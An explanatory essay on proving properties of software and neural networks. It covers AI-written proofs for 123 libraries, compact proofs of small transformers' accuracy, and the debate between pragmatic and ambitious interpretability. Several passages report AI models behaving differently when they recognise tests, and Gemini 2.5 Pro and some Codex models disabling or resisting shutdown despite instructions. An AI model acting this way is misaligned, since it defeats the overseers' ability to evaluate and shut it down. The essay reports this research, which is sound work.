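The function returns a negative number only if P eventually stops, so the checker would also determine whether P stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

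The theorem doesn't rule out methods that work on particular programs, or tools that sometimes return "don't know". It also doesn't apply to a single prediction by a language model. If the length of prompts is limited, the number of possible prompts is finite, and in principle someone could try them all. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to try in practice. People therefore need arguments that cover inputs they haven't tried, for networks as well as programs.

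Code that anyone can read also surprises the people who maintain it. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, both open source, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic also ran the model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these by late May and confirmed 1,726, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

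### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, or running a small test program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A proof can cover the inputs that fuzzing misses. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs written by Claude about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

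According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover them all because it is based on the code, not on checking each input. For example, if a loop reads entry i of a list and always stops when i reaches the list's length, it never reads past the end, however long the list is.

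Such proofs are much longer than the programs they verify. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. For CompCert, an earlier verified compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler's code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

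A proof establishes only the property that someone chose to prove. Someone could prove that the postage function never crashes without discovering its odd discount. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of fault, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, a logic bug, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To catch the discount, someone would have to specify that a heavier parcel never costs less. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing such specifications and choosing the right assumptions.

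The assumptions behind a proof can also be wrong. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the runtime, the underlying software that the proof assumed was correct. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers have to trust.

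The specification is harder to write for a language model. Nobody has a formal definition of a tactful or honest answer, so much of what people want from a model can't be stated precisely enough to prove. A proof about a network is easier to attempt when the task has an exact right answer.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible lists.

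By studying one network and then checking the others, they found a simple method:

```
share of each position  ∝  exp(1.24 × the number there)
score of each answer    =  total share of the positions that hold it
answer                  =  the highest score
```

Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. In the list 40, 39, 12, 3, the 40 gets 77% of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. The description also implies that the largest number's lead in attention is narrowest when the other three numbers are all just below it. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only 53%.

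It also has known exceptions. The networks reliably copy only numbers above about 6, so they may fail on lists that contain nothing larger. Only about one list in 7,000 is like that, and these lists account for less than a fifth of the errors.

Gross and colleagues used this description to prove lower limits on each network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a computation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the computation's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. Where the description doesn't explain part of the network, the proof assumes that this part reduces accuracy as much as possible, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation may make the same explanation look much better.

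The longest proof runs the network on every list, so it requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter one, called cubic, uses the fact that attention averages the values at different positions. Take the list 12, 40, 3, 25. The proof checks simpler lists that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 25, where the network makes its prediction. These lists contain at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 3, 40, 3, 25. A mixture of 12 and 3 can't push the network closer to a wrong answer than the worse of the two can alone, so if the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original. The proof therefore checks about 87,000 combinations of three numbers, with a few variants of each, instead of nearly 17 million lists.

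The shortest proofs, called sub-cubic, avoid checking combinations of three numbers. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, they can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most misleading of them is present.

Worst-case assumptions can easily be too pessimistic. Suppose the right answer's lead over the others is the sum of two parts, A and B:

| Largest number | Part A | Part B | Lead |
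|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | −1 to 0 | 9 to 10 |
| 41 | 0 | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |

The lead is never less than 9. But a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines part A for 41 with part B for 40. That bound is too low to show that the network is right. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of part B into part A. Part A then becomes 9.5 in both rows, and the remainder of part B is at worst −0.5, so the proof recovers a lead of 9. This change doubled the accuracy that their main sub-cubic proof could guarantee.

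| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower for shorter proofs because they use worst-case assumptions about more of the network. The cubic proof is four million times shorter, yet its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It also identifies the lists it covers, so a reader can be certain of the network's answer on each of them without running the network on it.

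The guarantee can also be used to grade the explanation. If a certain matrix had a single channel, the attention scores would depend only on size. In the trained networks, its strongest channel is about 620 times as strong as the next. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be higher for networks with a higher ratio, where the description is more faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Like surprise accounting, they penalise a vague explanation for what it leaves out.

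### Why small unexplained errors add up

The matrix with one dominant channel is a product of four others. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by simplifying each of those four to a single channel as well. The error in each was small, but they had no short argument for how the errors combined, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. Its limit on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost nothing.

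For example, suppose 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If their effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all the effects having the same sign must allow for a change of 1. If each later layer could at worst double the error it receives, the error the proof must allow for would grow to about 1,000 after ten layers, even if the real error stayed near 0.1.

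Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the errors just happen not to accumulate, with no short, readable reason why. If so, a readable description of a large network could be nearly right and still support no useful guarantee. Programs avoid much of this difficulty because their parts usually meet exact conditions. For example, an index less than the length of a list stays valid however many other functions the program calls, provided none of them changes the index or the list.

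They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded the project, has done this with its mechanistic estimates. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists two later papers on compact proofs, from 2024 and 2025, but nobody appears to have published a comparable proof for a full language model. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal also co-wrote Anthropic's October 2026 work on software, where proofs now cover widely used code.

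### Problems that need less than a proof

Programmers who never prove anything about source code still use it to predict failures, find causes and change one behaviour at a time. A partial description of a network might be enough for the same purposes. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work on specific problems instead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* reports that Nanda, who leads the team, had already said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want.

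Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and lists several obstacles:

- Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave large errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models often repair themselves. When researchers disable one part, others compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the part normally does.
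- Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning, conversations and external tools, so explaining one token explains little of what they do.
- Networks that are readable by design remain too expensive to build at the size of leading models.

The team had also found that it could easily fool itself. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how much accuracy was enough or what it would be good for. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, classifiers built from autoencoder features generally handled unfamiliar data no better than ordinary classifiers. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows facts about a person or place.

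The team now prefers to choose a practical problem, find a test that measures progress on it and try the simplest methods first. Its main example is an Anthropic project. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

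This was a targeted change based on very little understanding, and it corrected a misleading result. However, if the direction also contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely.

Finding a cause may not require looking inside the model. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt so that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. This is good evidence about that model in that situation, but another group found that some of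 OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

A partial description can also suggest how to build something. One project compared a model trained to reason with the model it came from. The two differed mainly at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. The older model could continue such sentences reasonably well but was bad at starting them at the right points. The researchers therefore used the older model to generate the text and the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives similar examples from model design, including improved architectures that resulted from the discovery of induction heads.

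Google DeepMind's team thinks these successes all reflect progress on the clear structure that seems to explain the main features of a network's behaviour. Researchers have made little progress on the long tail of messy rules that also seem to affect performance. Describing the clear structure can be enough to fix a known problem, but one of the messy rules could still matter on the next input.

### The argument for continuing to aim at full understanding

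Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. Switching to a proper debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He expects seeing the whole state to matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would if a model were deliberately hiding its aims.

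Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to remain useful as models change. People sometimes fix broken software by switching settings until it works, without knowing when it will break again. Someone who knows why a fix works is more likely to notice when the reason no longer applies. The edits that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping, for example, didn't show what would happen in a different model.

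He disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks good tests. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from descriptions, or scramble everything that should be irrelevant if an explanation is correct, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers use weaker tests, which they can make stricter over time. He points to progress since 2022, when a well-known circuit for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. OpenAI's sparse models needed about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of similar complexity, although those models were built to be readable. His next goal is a readable version of GPT-1, a small model from 2018.

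Commenters on both posts disagree about what people can achieve. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic of the move argues that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. A longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomes the move and thinks the field's failure was foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal essay, objects to mixing the two aims and urges researchers to commit to either understanding the machine or improving a measured result.

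The two camps are closer than they appear in these exchanges. Google DeepMind's team wants ambitious work to continue as one approach among several, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. The pragmatic case is stronger for someone with a specific fault to fix today, because it has working examples. But none of those examples supports conclusions about inputs very different from the ones the researchers tried. Gao hopes deeper understanding will eventually make such conclusions possible.

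### Inputs unlike the ones people tested

Suppose someone described the postage function after watching 10,000 parcels, none heavier than 20 kg. "Multiply the weight by 9 abroad and by 4 at home" would match every observed price but be wrong for every heavier parcel. If the 10,000 were a random sample of light parcels, they would be good evidence that the description fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 light parcels, but no evidence about heavy ones. Someone reading the source code can see the condition `weight_kg > 20` without observing a heavy parcel.

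Goodfire's neuron descriptions, which had performed well on ordinary text, are open to the same objection, as testingthewaters argued in the November 2026 post on datasets. Testingthewaters recommends testing descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make some models behave strangely), and the system prompts and statements of principles that companies emphasise in training. Testingthewaters also proposes generating a small random world with hidden states, giving the model a series of observations from it and asking for the next one. This would be a fair test of whether a description covers patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because the experimenter knows the world's rules and the model can't have memorised them.

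No finite set of tests can remove the problem entirely. A commenter on Gao's post points out that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The compact proofs do this for lists of four numbers by assuming the worst case for everything unexplained, which makes them so weak when the errors combine.

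Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small group of inputs but none for all of them. These explanations would still be useful if people could tell which one applied to a new prompt, as they can for parcels by checking the weight condition. Circuit tracing offers a rough warning, because researchers can at least tell from a graph full of error nodes, like the one for the request in scrambled spelling, that their features don't cover the prompt.
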